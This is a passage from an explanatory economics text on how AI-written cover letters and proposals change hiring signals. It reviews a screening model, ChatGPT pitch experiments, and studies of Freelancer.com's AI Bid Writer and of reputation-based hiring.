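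Clients have more to read because proposals have become longer and more numerous. Reading every proposal for a typical coding job meant about 2,600 words before ChatGPT and 6,900 after. Recruiters at larger employers may be working harder to keep up. Ashby (2026) looked at more than 180,000 jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and found that recruiters' workload had grown sharply since 2021, while the time to hire had stayed about the same. In New Zealand, by contrast, about half of businesses told the HR-software company Employment Hero that they had lost good candidates because their hiring process was too slow (Edmunds, 2026, *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*).

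Readers can also protect themselves by not reading everything. A client who stops after 30 proposals reads all of them when 29 arrive, but fewer than half when 63 arrive. Freelancer.com sorts applications mostly by the worker's reputation and past performance rather than the proposal's content, so the unread ones are likely to include many from newcomers.

Larger employers often use software filters to do the same job, but only 21% of the recruiters in a survey that Walker cites were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified people. However, about 49% of hiring managers said that using AI had improved the quality of candidates.

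In the Employment Hero research, 44% of workers said that an employer had stopped replying to them during a job search, and 40% said they had received little or no feedback after a rejection. AI is only partly responsible, because New Zealand's unemployment was at its highest since 2015. Employers also cause some of the wasted effort. Walker reports Greenhouse's estimate that employers aren't actively trying to fill 18–22% of the jobs advertised in a typical quarter.

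When employers ignore an application, somebody who wrote it carefully loses much more time than somebody who used a bot. If employers read only half of all applications, an applicant who spends an hour on each works two hours, on average, for every one that gets read, while an applicant with a bot loses only a few seconds. Careful writers then have a reason to automate too, which makes the pile bigger for everyone.

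## When AI help hides ability and when it reveals it

In the first worked example, AI helped less able applicants at the expense of able ones, and in a later one a writing tool did the reverse. Cowgill and colleagues built a model that covers both cases. In it, the outcome depends on how much the boost from AI varies between applicants, and on whether experts tend to get a larger or smaller boost than non-experts.

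### The model

In the model, a reader sees the quality of an applicant's text, which is

text quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The reader is looking for expertise. The AI boost is how much AI improves an applicant's text, and noise is everything else that affects the text, such as writing on a bad day. The reader knows whether AI was available, but not how much it helped any one applicant.

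In this model, AI improves some applicants' texts more than others, so a reader can mistake a large boost for expertise. If the boost were the same for everyone, the reader could subtract it. Effort doesn't mislead the reader, because every applicant gets the same reward for a slightly better text, so they all make the same effort and the reader can subtract it.

Let *N*, *B* and *E* be the variances of expertise, boost and noise. Let *C* be the covariance between boost and expertise, which is positive if AI tends to help experts more and negative if it tends to help non-experts more. The reader's average squared error is

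(1 − *ρ*²) × *N*

where *ρ* is the correlation between expertise and text quality. If the text reveals nothing, *ρ* is 0, and the reader can only guess that everyone is average, which gives an error of *N*. If the text reveals expertise perfectly, the error is zero.

A squared correlation is the squared covariance of two things divided by the product of their variances. Without AI, text quality varies with expertise and noise, so its variance is *N* + *E*. Its covariance with expertise is just *N*, because noise has nothing to do with expertise. This gives

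*ρ*² = *N* / (*N* + *E*)

AI adds *C* to the covariance and *B* + 2*C* to the variance of the text, so

*ρ*² = (*N* + *C*)² / [*N* × (*N* + 2*C* + *B* + *E*)]

For example, suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 0.5.

| Situation | Variance of text quality | *ρ*² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI helps non-experts more (*C* = −0.4) | 1.7 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
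| AI boost unrelated to expertise (*C* = 0) | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| AI helps experts more (*C* = +0.4) | 3.3 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

AI narrows the differences between applicants' texts (compression) only in the second row. In the model, this happens only if *C* is below −*B*/2, which is −0.25 here. But the reader also learns less in the third row, where the texts differ more than before, because the extra differences only reflect how much AI helped each person.

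### Why only extreme covariances improve accuracy

Cowgill and colleagues prove that AI makes readers more accurate only if *C* is above one cutoff or below another. The upper cutoff is

*N* / (*N* + *E*) × [√(*E*² + *B*(*N* + *E*)) − *E*]

which is about 0.21 in the example. If AI helps experts only slightly more than others, say *C* = 0.1, readers still do worse than without AI. The extra help for experts has to outweigh the confusion that comes from differences in boost.

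The lower cutoff is stranger. As AI helps non-experts more, their texts catch up with those of experts, and *ρ* falls to zero. With even more help, non-experts' texts would overtake experts', and readers could learn to find the experts by picking the applicants with the worst letters.

This cannot happen in the example, because the lower cutoff is −1.21 and *C* cannot go below −0.71 when the variances are 1 and 0.5. Under the formulas, it can happen only if the standard deviation of the boost is more than twice that of expertise. The paper's own illustration, with a boost variance of 2, doesn't meet that condition. Cowgill and colleagues also suspect that this case is unlikely, so in practice AI probably has to favour experts to make screening more accurate.

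### Which applicants gain

On average, the reader credits an applicant with *ρ*² times the distance between their expertise and the average. In the example, someone one point above average gets credit for 0.50 points without AI. With AI, the credit is 0.21 points if AI helps non-experts more, 0.40 if the boost is unrelated to expertise and 0.59 if AI helps experts more. The reader marks down someone one point below average by the same amounts. So whenever AI makes text less informative, experts lose on average and non-experts gain.

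AI also helps some applicants more than others. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, an applicant one point above average in expertise with an average boost writes as well as one with average expertise and a boost one point above average. The reader gives both 0.40 points of credit. An applicant whose boost is positive but half a point below average loses 0.20 points, even though AI improved their text.

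In the model, readers pay each applicant a fixed share of what they think the applicant is worth. Readers' mistakes cancel out on average, so AI moves pay between applicants without changing the total. Applicants as a group may gain a little from making less effort, since effort rises and falls with the weight readers give the text. In the example, that weight drops from 0.50 to between 0.35 and 0.42, depending on *C*.

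### Muddled information

The problem is older than AI writing tools. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers people who differ in their "natural action", meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, meaning how easily they can raise their score on a measure. When the measure reflects both, an observer cannot tell whether someone with a high score is naturally good or just good at gaming.

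A simplified version shows why higher stakes can make a score less reliable. In it, a score equals natural performance plus *m* times gaming ability, where *m* is larger when a high score brings a larger reward or is easier to fake. If natural performance has a variance of 1 and gaming ability has an unrelated variance of 0.5, the squared correlation between score and natural performance is 1 / (1 + 0.5*m*²). It falls from 1 when nobody games the score (*m* = 0) to 0.67 when *m* is 1 and 0.33 when *m* is 2. By this reasoning, letters should be least reliable in applications for the most attractive jobs and the largest grants.

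In slides on their later work, Frankel and Kartik list willingness to cheat and how much a person stands to gain as parts of gaming ability, alongside technical skill. Two applicants may use the same chatbot equally well, but only one may be willing to let it invent a past project.

The theory also implies that having more readers can make each reader worse off. A freelancer has more reason to polish a profile that a hundred clients will see than one that only one client will see, so each of the hundred learns less from it than the single client would.

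Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommend that decision-makers commit in advance to giving manipulable data less weight than they would otherwise want to. For example, a funder might announce that the written pitch counts for at most 10 points out of 100. Applicants would then have less reason to game the pitch, so it would be more informative. The funder would have to keep to the limit even when the pitches became more honest and it was tempted to give them more weight.

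### The hiring and start-up experiments

Cowgill and colleagues tested their model in spring and summer 2023 with participants from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. In the hiring experiment, people with experience in either data science or management consulting wrote pitches for jobs in both fields. In the start-up experiment, entrepreneurs from retail or education pitched business ideas in both sectors. Participants writing about the unfamiliar field had to make their experience sound as relevant as possible.

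The 343 writers first wrote both pitches without AI, and then the researchers encouraged them to improve both with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant hiring or investing experience each read eight randomly chosen pitches. For each pitch, they estimated the probability that the writer had worked in the field, in bands 20 percentage points wide, and rated the pitch from 1 to 5. They also said how much they would pay, up to $100, for a background check on the job candidate or market research on the business idea.

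Readers knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped write, and they knew that qualified and unqualified writers were equally likely to have used it. Everyone earned about $12 an hour. The researchers told readers that the writers were being rewarded for convincing them, and said the readers' answers would be checked against the facts. But nobody could win a real job or investment, and readers did not have to pay the amounts they named.

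The same people wrote as experts and as non-experts, so differences in general writing ability or skill with ChatGPT cannot explain why one set of pitches was better. But this also means that the experiments tested whether readers could spot knowledge of a field, not whether they could spot the more able of two people.

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, out of 5 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
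| Variance of ratings | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Average stated chance that the writer is an expert | 45% | 45% |
| Readers' uncertainty | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Average squared error | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Amount readers would pay for more evidence | $37.27 | $39.37 |

Readers rated the assisted pitches slightly higher but did not think their writers were more likely to be experts. They seem to have subtracted the average boost, as readers do in the model. So using ChatGPT gave writers no advantage on average when readers knew about it. Revision may also explain some of the higher ratings, because the ChatGPT version was always a second draft.

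### How much accuracy did readers lose?

Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4 to 9%. The 4% is the increase in readers' uncertainty, calculated as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability a reader gives that an applicant is an expert. The 9% is the increase in the squared difference between *p* and the truth, measured on a log scale. On the ordinary scale, the squared difference rose by only about 1%, which is well within the range expected by chance.

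The log scale gives small errors a lot of weight, so a move from almost exactly right to roughly right counts as a big loss. With ChatGPT, readers became more cautious. The share of answers in the band closest to the truth fell from 22% to 19%, but the share in the band furthest from the truth also fell, from 17% to 16%.

More caution may have been a good thing, because these readers were overconfident. Answering 50% every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the 0.30 that readers had without ChatGPT. In the model, uncertainty and squared error are equal on average only when readers' confidence is justified. These readers' errors were much larger than their stated uncertainty implied.

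A simpler test is how well readers separated experts from non-experts. Based on counts in the paper's appendix, readers without ChatGPT in play gave experts a 47.2% chance of being experts and non-experts a 42.4% chance. With ChatGPT, the figures were 46.7% and 43.7%. The gap shrank from about 5 points to 3, with non-experts gaining and experts losing. This fits the model, but the change is small and could be due to chance. Even without ChatGPT, readers could tell little about expertise from the pitches.

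Readers would have paid 6 to 9% more for other evidence, or just over $2 per pitch, when pitches were AI-assisted, which is the clearest sign that they trusted those pitches less. When a follow-up survey asked what evidence they would want beyond text, people with hiring experience most often chose an interview, while investors chose market research. Some employers may instead use cheaper clues about a candidate's background. In its summary of the study, Columbia Business School warns that anyone adopting screening methods in response to AI must guard against systematic bias.

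### Did ChatGPT help non-experts more?

To estimate the covariance, Cowgill and colleagues compared ratings of the same writer's pitch for the same field with and without ChatGPT. They found a covariance of −0.012 (p = 0.072). Since half the pitches came from experts, this means ChatGPT raised non-experts' ratings about 0.05 points more than experts' on the five-point scale.

That difference is small, and it may be less certain than the p-value suggests. In another part of the paper, experts' ratings were 0.18 points higher than non-experts' without ChatGPT and 0.13 points higher with it, each with a standard error of about 0.045. If those estimates are independent, the 0.05-point difference between them is smaller than its standard error. The covariance estimate uses 16,089 pairs built from about 6,400 ratings, so many pairs share a rating. Treating the pairs as independent would make the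 result look too precise.

The covariance is also too small to explain the compression. In the model, AI changes the variance of the texts by *B* + 2*C*, so a *C* of −0.012 can lower it by at most 0.024, but the variance of the ratings fell by about 0.14. (The paper also reports a fall of 54%, but this is on a log scale and partly reflects the average rating moving closer to 3, the middle score.) The variance of a computer-scored measure of reading level fell much further, by 56%.

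A likely explanation is that ChatGPT also removed noise, such as clumsy sentences that had nothing to do with expertise. In the model, AI leaves noise unchanged. If AI instead cut the noise variance in the earlier example from 1 to 0.25 and changed nothing else, the variance of text quality would fall from 2 to 1.25 and *ρ*² would rise from 0.50 to 0.80. The texts would be more alike but more informative, as the clarity view predicts. Compression alone is therefore weak evidence that readers are learning less.

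### Writers from non-English-speaking countries

The average combines opposite results for two groups of writers. For writers in Australia, Britain, Canada, South Africa and the United States, the estimated covariance was −0.034, meaning that ChatGPT raised non-experts' ratings by about 0.14 points more than experts'. For writers in other countries, such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, it was +0.056, meaning that experts gained about 0.22 points more than non-experts.

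Readers' accuracy changed in the direction the model predicts. On the log scale, ChatGPT increased squared errors by about 19% for writers in English-speaking countries and reduced them by about 16% for writers elsewhere. In English-speaking countries, non-experts gained at the experts' expense. Elsewhere, experts gained because readers could recognize them more easily, and non-experts lost.

Cowgill and colleagues suggest that questioning a chatbot and catching its mistakes takes good English. Someone with weak English who has spent a career in education may still know the English names of teaching software and use them to steer ChatGPT. A newcomer with weak English lacks those terms too. In support of this, experts in non-English-speaking countries were somewhat more likely than non-experts there to change the subject of their pitch after using ChatGPT.

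The result is fragile. It depends on the log measure of error, and the difference between the two groups is not significant for readers' uncertainty or in a smaller analysis that compares readers only before they had seen both kinds of pitch. ChatGPT may have helped non-native experts stand out from other non-native writers, but it didn't help non-native writers as a group catch up. Their ratings rose by about 2%, compared with 7% for writers in English-speaking countries.

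The effect may also have changed since 2023. If knowing how to prompt a chatbot mattered then, it should matter less with tools that can write a good pitch from a short request in any language. That change would help non-experts most and could turn a positive covariance negative.

### Tasks that leave room to excel

On some tasks, experts may gain more from AI than novices do. Cowgill and colleagues describe a demonstration by the science communicator Cleo Abram, who made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E and had a trained artist do the same. About 3,000 people rated the pictures without knowing who had made them. AI improved both people's pictures, but it helped the artist more, because the artist could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history. The demonstration compared only one artist with one novice, so it shows that experts can gain more from AI but not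 that this is common.

Cowgill told the podcast *Justified Posteriors* that negative covariances may be common because many tests have a maximum that too many people can almost reach. An expert's cover letter is already nearly as good as a cover letter can be, so AI mostly helps everyone else catch up. An open-ended data analysis gives an expert more room to use AI in ways a novice wouldn't think of. On this view, an employer who wants AI to reveal ability should set a harder task, and one that stays hard as the tools improve.

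### When skill with AI is worth hiring

In the model, readers want only unaided expertise. Cowgill defended this assumption in the interview by saying that workers may sometimes have to rely on what they know, without AI. That is a good reason to value unaided expertise, but it doesn't justify valuing nothing else, since many employers now expect people to use AI every day.

If the skill behind an applicant's AI boost is worth as much at work as expertise, the employer wants to know the sum of expertise and boost. In the example where the two are unrelated, an unassisted text has a squared correlation of only 0.33 with this sum, because it contains no information about skill with AI. An assisted text has a squared correlation of 0.60, so AI makes the text a better guide to what the employer wants to know, even though it makes the text a worse guide to expertise alone.

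How much an AI-assisted letter reveals about an applicant's ability depends on whether people who get a good letter out of AI would also use AI well in the job. That was more plausible in 2023, when writers had to give ChatGPT good instructions and correct its mistakes. When applicants use a one-click letter writer or an agent that sends applications on its own, the improvement in their letters mostly reflects which product they chose.

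### When readers don't know who had help

The model's other main assumption is that readers know AI is available and how much it helps on average. The experiments went further and labelled the assisted pitches, which employers usually can't do. Cowgill said this was meant to capture the long run, when every reader will assume that applicants had access to AI, and that it fits a year like 2024 less well.

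By late 2026, most readers probably assume this. But they may misjudge the average boost, especially as new models keep changing it, and some applicants still write without help. In the example, suppose that AI improves the average text by one point and is equally useful to experts and non-experts. A reader who has never heard of AI overrates assisted applicants by half a point on average. A reader who assumes that everybody used AI judges assisted applicants correctly on average but underrates unassisted ones by 0.4 points.

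## How AI-written letters lower the value of unassisted ones

Employers on Freelancer.com cannot see who used AI, so if they start to doubt well-tailored letters, they will also doubt those written without it. Cui and colleagues tested for this around the April 2023 launch of the site's AI Bid Writer. They found that tailoring a letter to the job did less to win callbacks after the launch, even for workers who had not used the tool. In their September 2025 draft, they also concluded that the tool won its users more callbacks, but they are much less sure of that in their November 2026 revision.

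### Who got the tool

Freelancer.com released the AI Bid Writer on April 19 without announcing it beforehand, and only members on the Plus plan or higher could use it. Free members could send 6 bids (applications) a month, Basic members 50 for $4.99, and Plus members 100 for $8.95. Purchases of plans with the tool did not rise after the launch, so most buyers probably paid for the extra bids. Some plans also let members bid on projects of $1,500 and up, according to the site's guide, *Freelancer memberships*.

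The data cover 5.8 million bids by about 283,000 workers on 114,000 jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a language for building websites. They run from January 19 to September 15, 2023. Workers with access to the tool sent about 85% of the bids. Nearly two thirds of these workers tried it at least once, and the tool wrote about 17% of all letters sent after the launch.

### Measuring tailoring by shared words

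Cui and colleagues scored each letter by how much its wording overlaps with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. A word's weight is the number of times it appears in the text multiplied by

log(*N* / (1 + *n*))

where *N* is the number of texts and *n* is how many of them contain the word. The score is 1 if the letter and the post use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

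Suppose a post consists of the words "scrolling", "WordPress" and "website", which appear in 9, 99 and 499 of 1,000 texts. Their weights are 4.6, 2.3 and 0.7. A letter containing only "WordPress" and "website" scores 0.46, while one containing only "scrolling" and "website" scores 0.90, because "scrolling" appears in fewer texts and so has a higher weight.

The score doesn't measure whether a letter makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, a client wanted a horizontally scrolling section on a WordPress site. A letter from the Bid Writer scored 0.354. A worker who hadn't used the tool sent a letter that scored 0.339, though it offered to add *vertical* scrolling "to ur WP Website" and ended with "Plz chat now bro!" A polite letter that never mentioned the job scored 0.001.

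Still, before the launch, employers were more likely to choose bids with letters that scored as more tailored. Among bids for the same job, one with a letter one standard deviation (0.134) more tailored was 0.10 percentage points more likely to win, a 17% increase relative to the average bid's 0.59% chance.

### What the tool did for people who had it

Cui and colleagues estimated the effect of access to the tool using difference-in-differences. They subtracted the change in outcomes for workers without the tool from the change for workers with it. If average tailoring rose by 0.05 for workers with the tool and 0.03 for those without it, the estimated effect would be 0.02.

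GPT-4 complicates this because OpenAI released it on March 14, only five weeks earlier, and it may have helped one group more than the other. The researchers therefore modelled each outcome as

outcome = worker's usual level + month's level + *β* × (has access, after launch) + *λ* × (has access, after GPT-4) + other factors

*λ* captures any sudden change in the gap between the groups after GPT-4's release, and *β* is the effect of access to the Bid Writer. This works only if GPT-4's effect on the gap had settled within a month, which is a strong assumption because workers with access sent about 19 bids in each week they were active and the others only 2. People who bid that often had more reason to keep finding new uses for GPT-4 in May and June, and the estimate of *β* would include any resulting gains as if the Bid Writer had caused them.

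Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, or about 19%. Workers used the tool for only a minority of their letters, so the estimated effect of using it is much larger, at 1.31 standard deviations. The result holds even if, without the tool, the groups would have diverged somewhat more after the launch than they ever had before it.

Workers who already tailored their letters well gained less. The effect of access was about half the average for workers one standard deviation above the mean in tailoring, and about one and a half times the average for those one standard deviation below. Some of this narrowing may be regression to the mean, because workers with unusually high scores before April would tend to score lower afterwards anyway. The paper's equation does not separate regression to the mean from the effect of access, although luck should matter less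 for workers who had already sent dozens of letters.

### Did better letters bring more callbacks?

Access raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2% of the earlier rate. The estimate is significant at the 5% level but fails the robustness tests that the tailoring result passed. In the main version of the test, the first month's effect is not clearly different from zero, even assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed identically. The estimate also depends heavily on the allowance for GPT-4 and doubles to 0.78 points without it.

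In the September 2025 draft, the researchers estimated that using the tool raised callbacks by 51%, and wrote that individual workers "clearly benefit". They have since revised the estimate to 44% and now call the evidence suggestive.

Even the revised estimate, that using the tool raised the callback rate by 3.2 percentage points, looks too high. Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring score by about 0.18, and before the launch, an increase of that size was associated with a callback rate about 0.65 points higher, roughly a fifth of the estimate. The tool may have improved letters in ways the score misses, such as grammar, but the estimate could also include the effects of GPT-4 or chance.

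If the measured advantage is real, most of it may be other workers' loss, as in the earlier example of 100 applicants competing for ten places. Suppose employers contacted the same total number of applicants as before. Workers with access submitted 85% of bids, so a gap of 3.8 callbacks per 1,000 bids would mean that they gained about 0.6 callbacks per 1,000 bids and everyone else lost about 3.2.

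### Editing the draft

Workers sent more than three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button. Those who had written well-tailored letters before the launch spent longer on the drafts. The average was 71 seconds, and workers at the 90th percentile of earlier tailoring spent about 42 seconds more than those at the 10th.

When a worker spent 3.2 minutes (one standard deviation) longer than usual on a draft, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher. That is a relative difference of about 66%, because only 0.44% of assisted bids led to an offer. Cui and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, since people may spend more time on the jobs that suit them best.

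The callback figures support that warning. The same extra editing was associated with only 10% more callbacks, so most of the difference in offers arose after the client had read the letter and started a conversation. We would expect this pattern if workers edited more when they wanted the job or knew how to do it. Even if editing caused the whole difference, a worker would need about 18 hours of editing to get one more offer, which may be why so few bothered.

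### Why readers discount everyone's letters

The 2025 draft includes a model, later dropped, of what happens when only some applicants have AI and readers cannot tell which. A letter's quality is the writer's ability plus random noise, plus a fixed boost *A* for anyone with the tool. If *h* is how far the letter is above the average before AI, the reader's best estimate of the writer's ability, relative to the average, is

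*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) × (*h* − *A* × *g*)

where *τ*² is the variance of ability, *σ*² is the variance of the noise, and *g* is the probability that a letter of that quality had help. In the draft's numerical example, both variances are 1, the boost is 1, and half of applicants have the tool.

| Letter quality (*h*) | Chance that it had help | Estimated ability before AI | Estimated ability with AI | Loss to an unassisted writer |
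|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 68% | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Once other applicants use AI, an unassisted writer gets less credit for the same letter. The best unassisted writers lose most, because a better letter is more likely to have had help. Among writers of equally good letters, readers judge correctly on average, but they underrate the unassisted writers and overrate the assisted ones.

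### How much less tailoring counted

Before the tool launched, letters that scored 0.3 higher received about 11 more callbacks per 1,000 bids, compared with an average of 64. After the launch, that difference fell by 52%, to about 5. Cui and colleagues then separated the letters written with the tool from the rest.

| Letters | Extra callbacks per 1,000 bids for a score 0.3 higher | Change |
|---|---|---|
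| All, before the launch | 11.3 | – |
| After the launch, written without the tool | 7.3 | −36% |
| After the launch, written with the tool | 3.4 | −70% |

The 36% fall mainly hurt workers who wrote careful letters without the tool. They still had to read the post and write about the client's problem, but they got only about two thirds of the earlier benefit. Workers with the tool also got less for each point of tailoring, but they could produce it with one click. Unassisted workers who sent everyone the same generic text had little benefit from tailoring to lose, and may even have done better relative to careful writers.

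The 70% fall suggests that employers recognized some of the tool's letters, which may have been easy to spot. In the scrolling example, both of the tool's letters contain the words "I understand that you need to add a horizontal scrolling section" and end by thanking the client for their consideration.

The link between tailoring a letter and getting an offer disappeared, which helps explain why Kessler, an economist, told Fortune (2026) that employers "stopped relying on cover letters in their hiring decisions". But a tailored letter still helped workers get a callback, and a client who has already talked to an applicant has less need of the letter.

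Tailoring was a minor factor in callbacks even before the launch. After accounting for price, reputation, the number of bids and who was bidding, it explained about 0.03% of the remaining variation in callbacks before the launch and about 0.01% after it. Such figures tend to be low when most applicants fail, but the headline 52% fall still began from a low starting point.

### Could something else explain the fall?

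After the tool launched, employers rewarded tailoring less, and this cannot be due only to more letters being tailored enough to satisfy them. Cui and colleagues divided letters into ten groups by how tailored they were. Before the launch, callbacks rose across the whole range, with no clear cutoff above which more tailoring stopped helping. Afterwards, employers rewarded letters at every level less, relative to the least tailored group.

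A more serious problem is that this part of the study has no comparison group. The researchers could compare workers with and without the tool, but every employer on the site faced the same influx of AI-written letters, so the 52% is a before-and-after difference. Anything else that changed how employers chose in spring 2023 could have contributed to it. The fall appeared in the first month after the launch and persisted until the data end in September, in estimates that allow for a separate change after GPT-4's release. This timing suggests that the tool was responsible but doesn't prove it.

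The fall is also larger than the 2025 model would predict. If the tool adds 1.31 standard deviations to the tailoring scores of 17% of letters, the variance across all letters rises from 1 to about 1.24. Employers who discounted tailoring correctly would then give each point 1/1.24 of its earlier weight, a fall of about a fifth. A fall of half suggests that something else contributed. The tool most helped applicants who were weak at tailoring, which the model leaves out and which would make the score less informative. Employers may also have overreacted, or they may have been reading many more AI-written letters than the researchers could count.

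### How many "unassisted" letters came from ChatGPT?

Cui and colleagues could see whether a worker had clicked the Bid Writer button, but not whether the worker had pasted in text from ChatGPT. Some of the letters in the group with the 36% fall were therefore AI-written too. If employers recognized those letters and ignored their tailoring, the group's average would fall even if employers trusted unassisted letters as much as before.

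A rough calculation suggests that ChatGPT use doesn't fully explain the 36% fall. If employers treated ChatGPT letters like the Bid Writer's and gave hand-written letters full credit, about half of the letters written without the Bid Writer would have to come from ChatGPT to produce a fall that large. That seems too high for mid-2023, when workers with the Bid Writer used it for only 19% of their bids, even though it cost them nothing extra and was easier to use than ChatGPT. Workers had also been using ChatGPT before April, so only the increase since then could explain the change.

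Truly unassisted letters therefore probably lost value, but by less than 36%. The people who kept writing their own letters may also have differed from those who switched to the tool, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The loss depends on readers being unable to tell whether a person or AI wrote a letter. *Labor market signals* (2026), a separate set of field experiments, found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. Good unassisted writers could therefore gain from the spread of AI if they could prove that their letters were their own, but a Freelancer.com bid offers no obvious way to do so.

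### Experienced employers and learning

Employers probably began to discount letters because they noticed that many sounded alike, or because they had heard about ChatGPT. They probably did not learn to do so from disappointing hires, as they would in Spence's model, because the discount appeared within a month and most employers on the site hire for a single project.

Employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch reduced the weight they gave tailoring by 51%, compared with 28% for the others. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers were more aware of the change because they remembered what letters used to look like. But these employers had also learned to give tailoring more weight to begin with, a habit that was out of date by May 2023, and the two groups ended up almost level. Before the launch, a tailoring score 0.3 higher brought about 15 extra callbacks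 per 1,000 bids from experienced employers and about 11 from the others. Afterward, it brought about 7 and 8.

### Hiring totals and wages

The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work did not visibly change after the launch. Average bids, winning bids and the spread of bids for each job did not visibly change either. Employers seem to have kept hiring about as many people at about the same prices, so any change was mostly in which workers they chose.

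These comparisons would miss a small effect, and they stop after five months. Completion is also a crude measure of quality, since a client may accept mediocre work to finish a project. Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market without written signals does predict lower wages and weaker hires.

### The shift to reputation

As employers gave less weight to letters, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger. The score summarizes the number and quality of past reviews, so newcomers cannot raise it by writing better, and it is hard to fake with AI.

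However, because the site lists workers with better reputations first, the link between reputation and hiring would also strengthen if employers got tired of similar letters and stopped reading sooner, even if they valued reputation no more than before. Freelancer Limited's *FY23 Business Update* (2024) gives a site-wide average of 42 bids per project for the last quarter of 2023, about the same as a year earlier, although Galdin and Silbert found a steep rise for coding jobs over a longer period. Freelancer Limited (2025) later reported an average of 54, which gives employers more reason to stop partway down the list.

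The 22% figure is uncertain too. In the 2025 draft, which measured reputation by a worker's rank among the bidders for a job, the link strengthened by only 5%. In both versions, reputation became a better predictor of callbacks but not of offers.

### What this means for newcomers

Suppose a newcomer's reputation score, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.2 below a rival's, but the newcomer's letter scores 0.3 higher for tailoring. Before the launch, the weaker reputation reduced callbacks by about 12 per 1,000 bids and the better letter added about 11, so the newcomer nearly matched the rival. After the launch, the weaker reputation reduced callbacks by about 14 and the better letter added only 5. That left the newcomer 9 callbacks behind, a large gap when the average was 64.

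This example goes beyond the estimates, which come from changes in the same worker's bids over time, not from comparisons between newcomers and veterans. Cui and colleagues did not report whether newcomers won fewer jobs after the launch. Their estimates of the tool's effect on its users also exclude anyone who joined after April 2023, because the method requires bids from before and after the launch. The harm to newcomers is therefore a plausible inference from how employers' choices changed, and the tool may have helped some newcomers write a convincing first letter.

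Newcomers on the free plan were probably in the worst position. They had 6 bids a month, no Bid Writer and few or no reviews, and careful writing, the one thing they could still improve for free, had lost part of its value. Outside freelance marketplaces, employers who stop trusting letters often have no ratings to use instead. Cui and colleagues expect the loss of information to do more harm there, especially to people applying for their first job.

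## Who is hired when letters no longer separate applicants

Cui and colleagues showed that employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to tailored letters, but not whether this led them to hire weaker workers. To address that question, Galdin and Silbert used their model of the site's pre-ChatGPT coding market to simulate hiring without informative letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The reliability of those figures depends on how the researchers measured letters, effort and ability.

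### Scoring a proposal

According to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the two economists started examining the site's data in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out. They noticed that specific, detailed proposals tended to win. To measure this on a large scale, they had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria.

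Five criteria concern tailoring: whether the worker has read the details of the post, written for this job in particular, understood the goal, understood how complex the task is, and offered a plan or useful questions. The other four concern general quality: relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. The score is

18/28 × (2 × tailoring marks + general marks)

and runs from 0 to 18. A proposal that is more than 96% identical to another by the same worker gets no tailoring marks. In a small check, the program's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other.

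Before ChatGPT, the average proposal scored 5.2, about the same as the 5.1 that a proposal would get with full marks on the general criteria and no tailoring.

In one of the paper's examples, a client wanted a Shopify store where customers could design their own blankets. One worker spent 33 seconds on an application that listed web tools and past sites, and it scored 6. Another spent just over two minutes on an application that scored 14.8. The second worker wrote in rough English but mentioned colours, text and photo uploads, and asked whether the job needed a private app.

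### What a better letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how score, price, reputation, country and arrival time affected employers' choices. They counted only proposals the employer had probably looked at, judging by clicks and position in the list. For an average job, that was about 12 of 29 proposals before ChatGPT and 17 of 63 afterwards.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
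|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut worth as much as one extra point | $9.20 | $3.30 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation of score | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation of reputation | $28 | $46 |

The value of a one-point improvement in a letter's score fell by 64%. The value of a one-standard-deviation improvement fell less, by 42%, because scores became more spread out as some workers used AI and others kept sending boilerplate. Improving a letter by three points helped a worker as much as a $28 price cut before ChatGPT, but only as much as a $10 cut in 2024. Reputation came to matter more, as Cui and colleagues also found.

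Before ChatGPT, three extra points were associated with a 30–40% higher chance of winning. That advantage started shrinking soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and was down to about 10% after the site introduced its own AI Bid Writer in April 2023. The timing suggests that both tools contributed to the decline. Like the fall in callbacks in the previous section, this is a before-and-after comparison without a group of unaffected employers.

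### Time spent on an application

Employers have no use for a good proposal in itself, so they must have taken it as a sign of something else. Galdin and Silbert argue that it showed effort, which they measure as the time between a worker first opening the post and applying. They could use this measure for about 70% of applications. It includes reading time, and it doesn't separate time spent thinking about the job from time spent on unrelated things.

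Before ChatGPT, workers tended to score higher on the applications they spent longer writing, so the link between time and score was not just due to better writers being slower. When a worker doubled their time, their score rose by about 0.4 points on average. This is only about a seventh of a standard deviation, so time was far from the only thing that affected the score.

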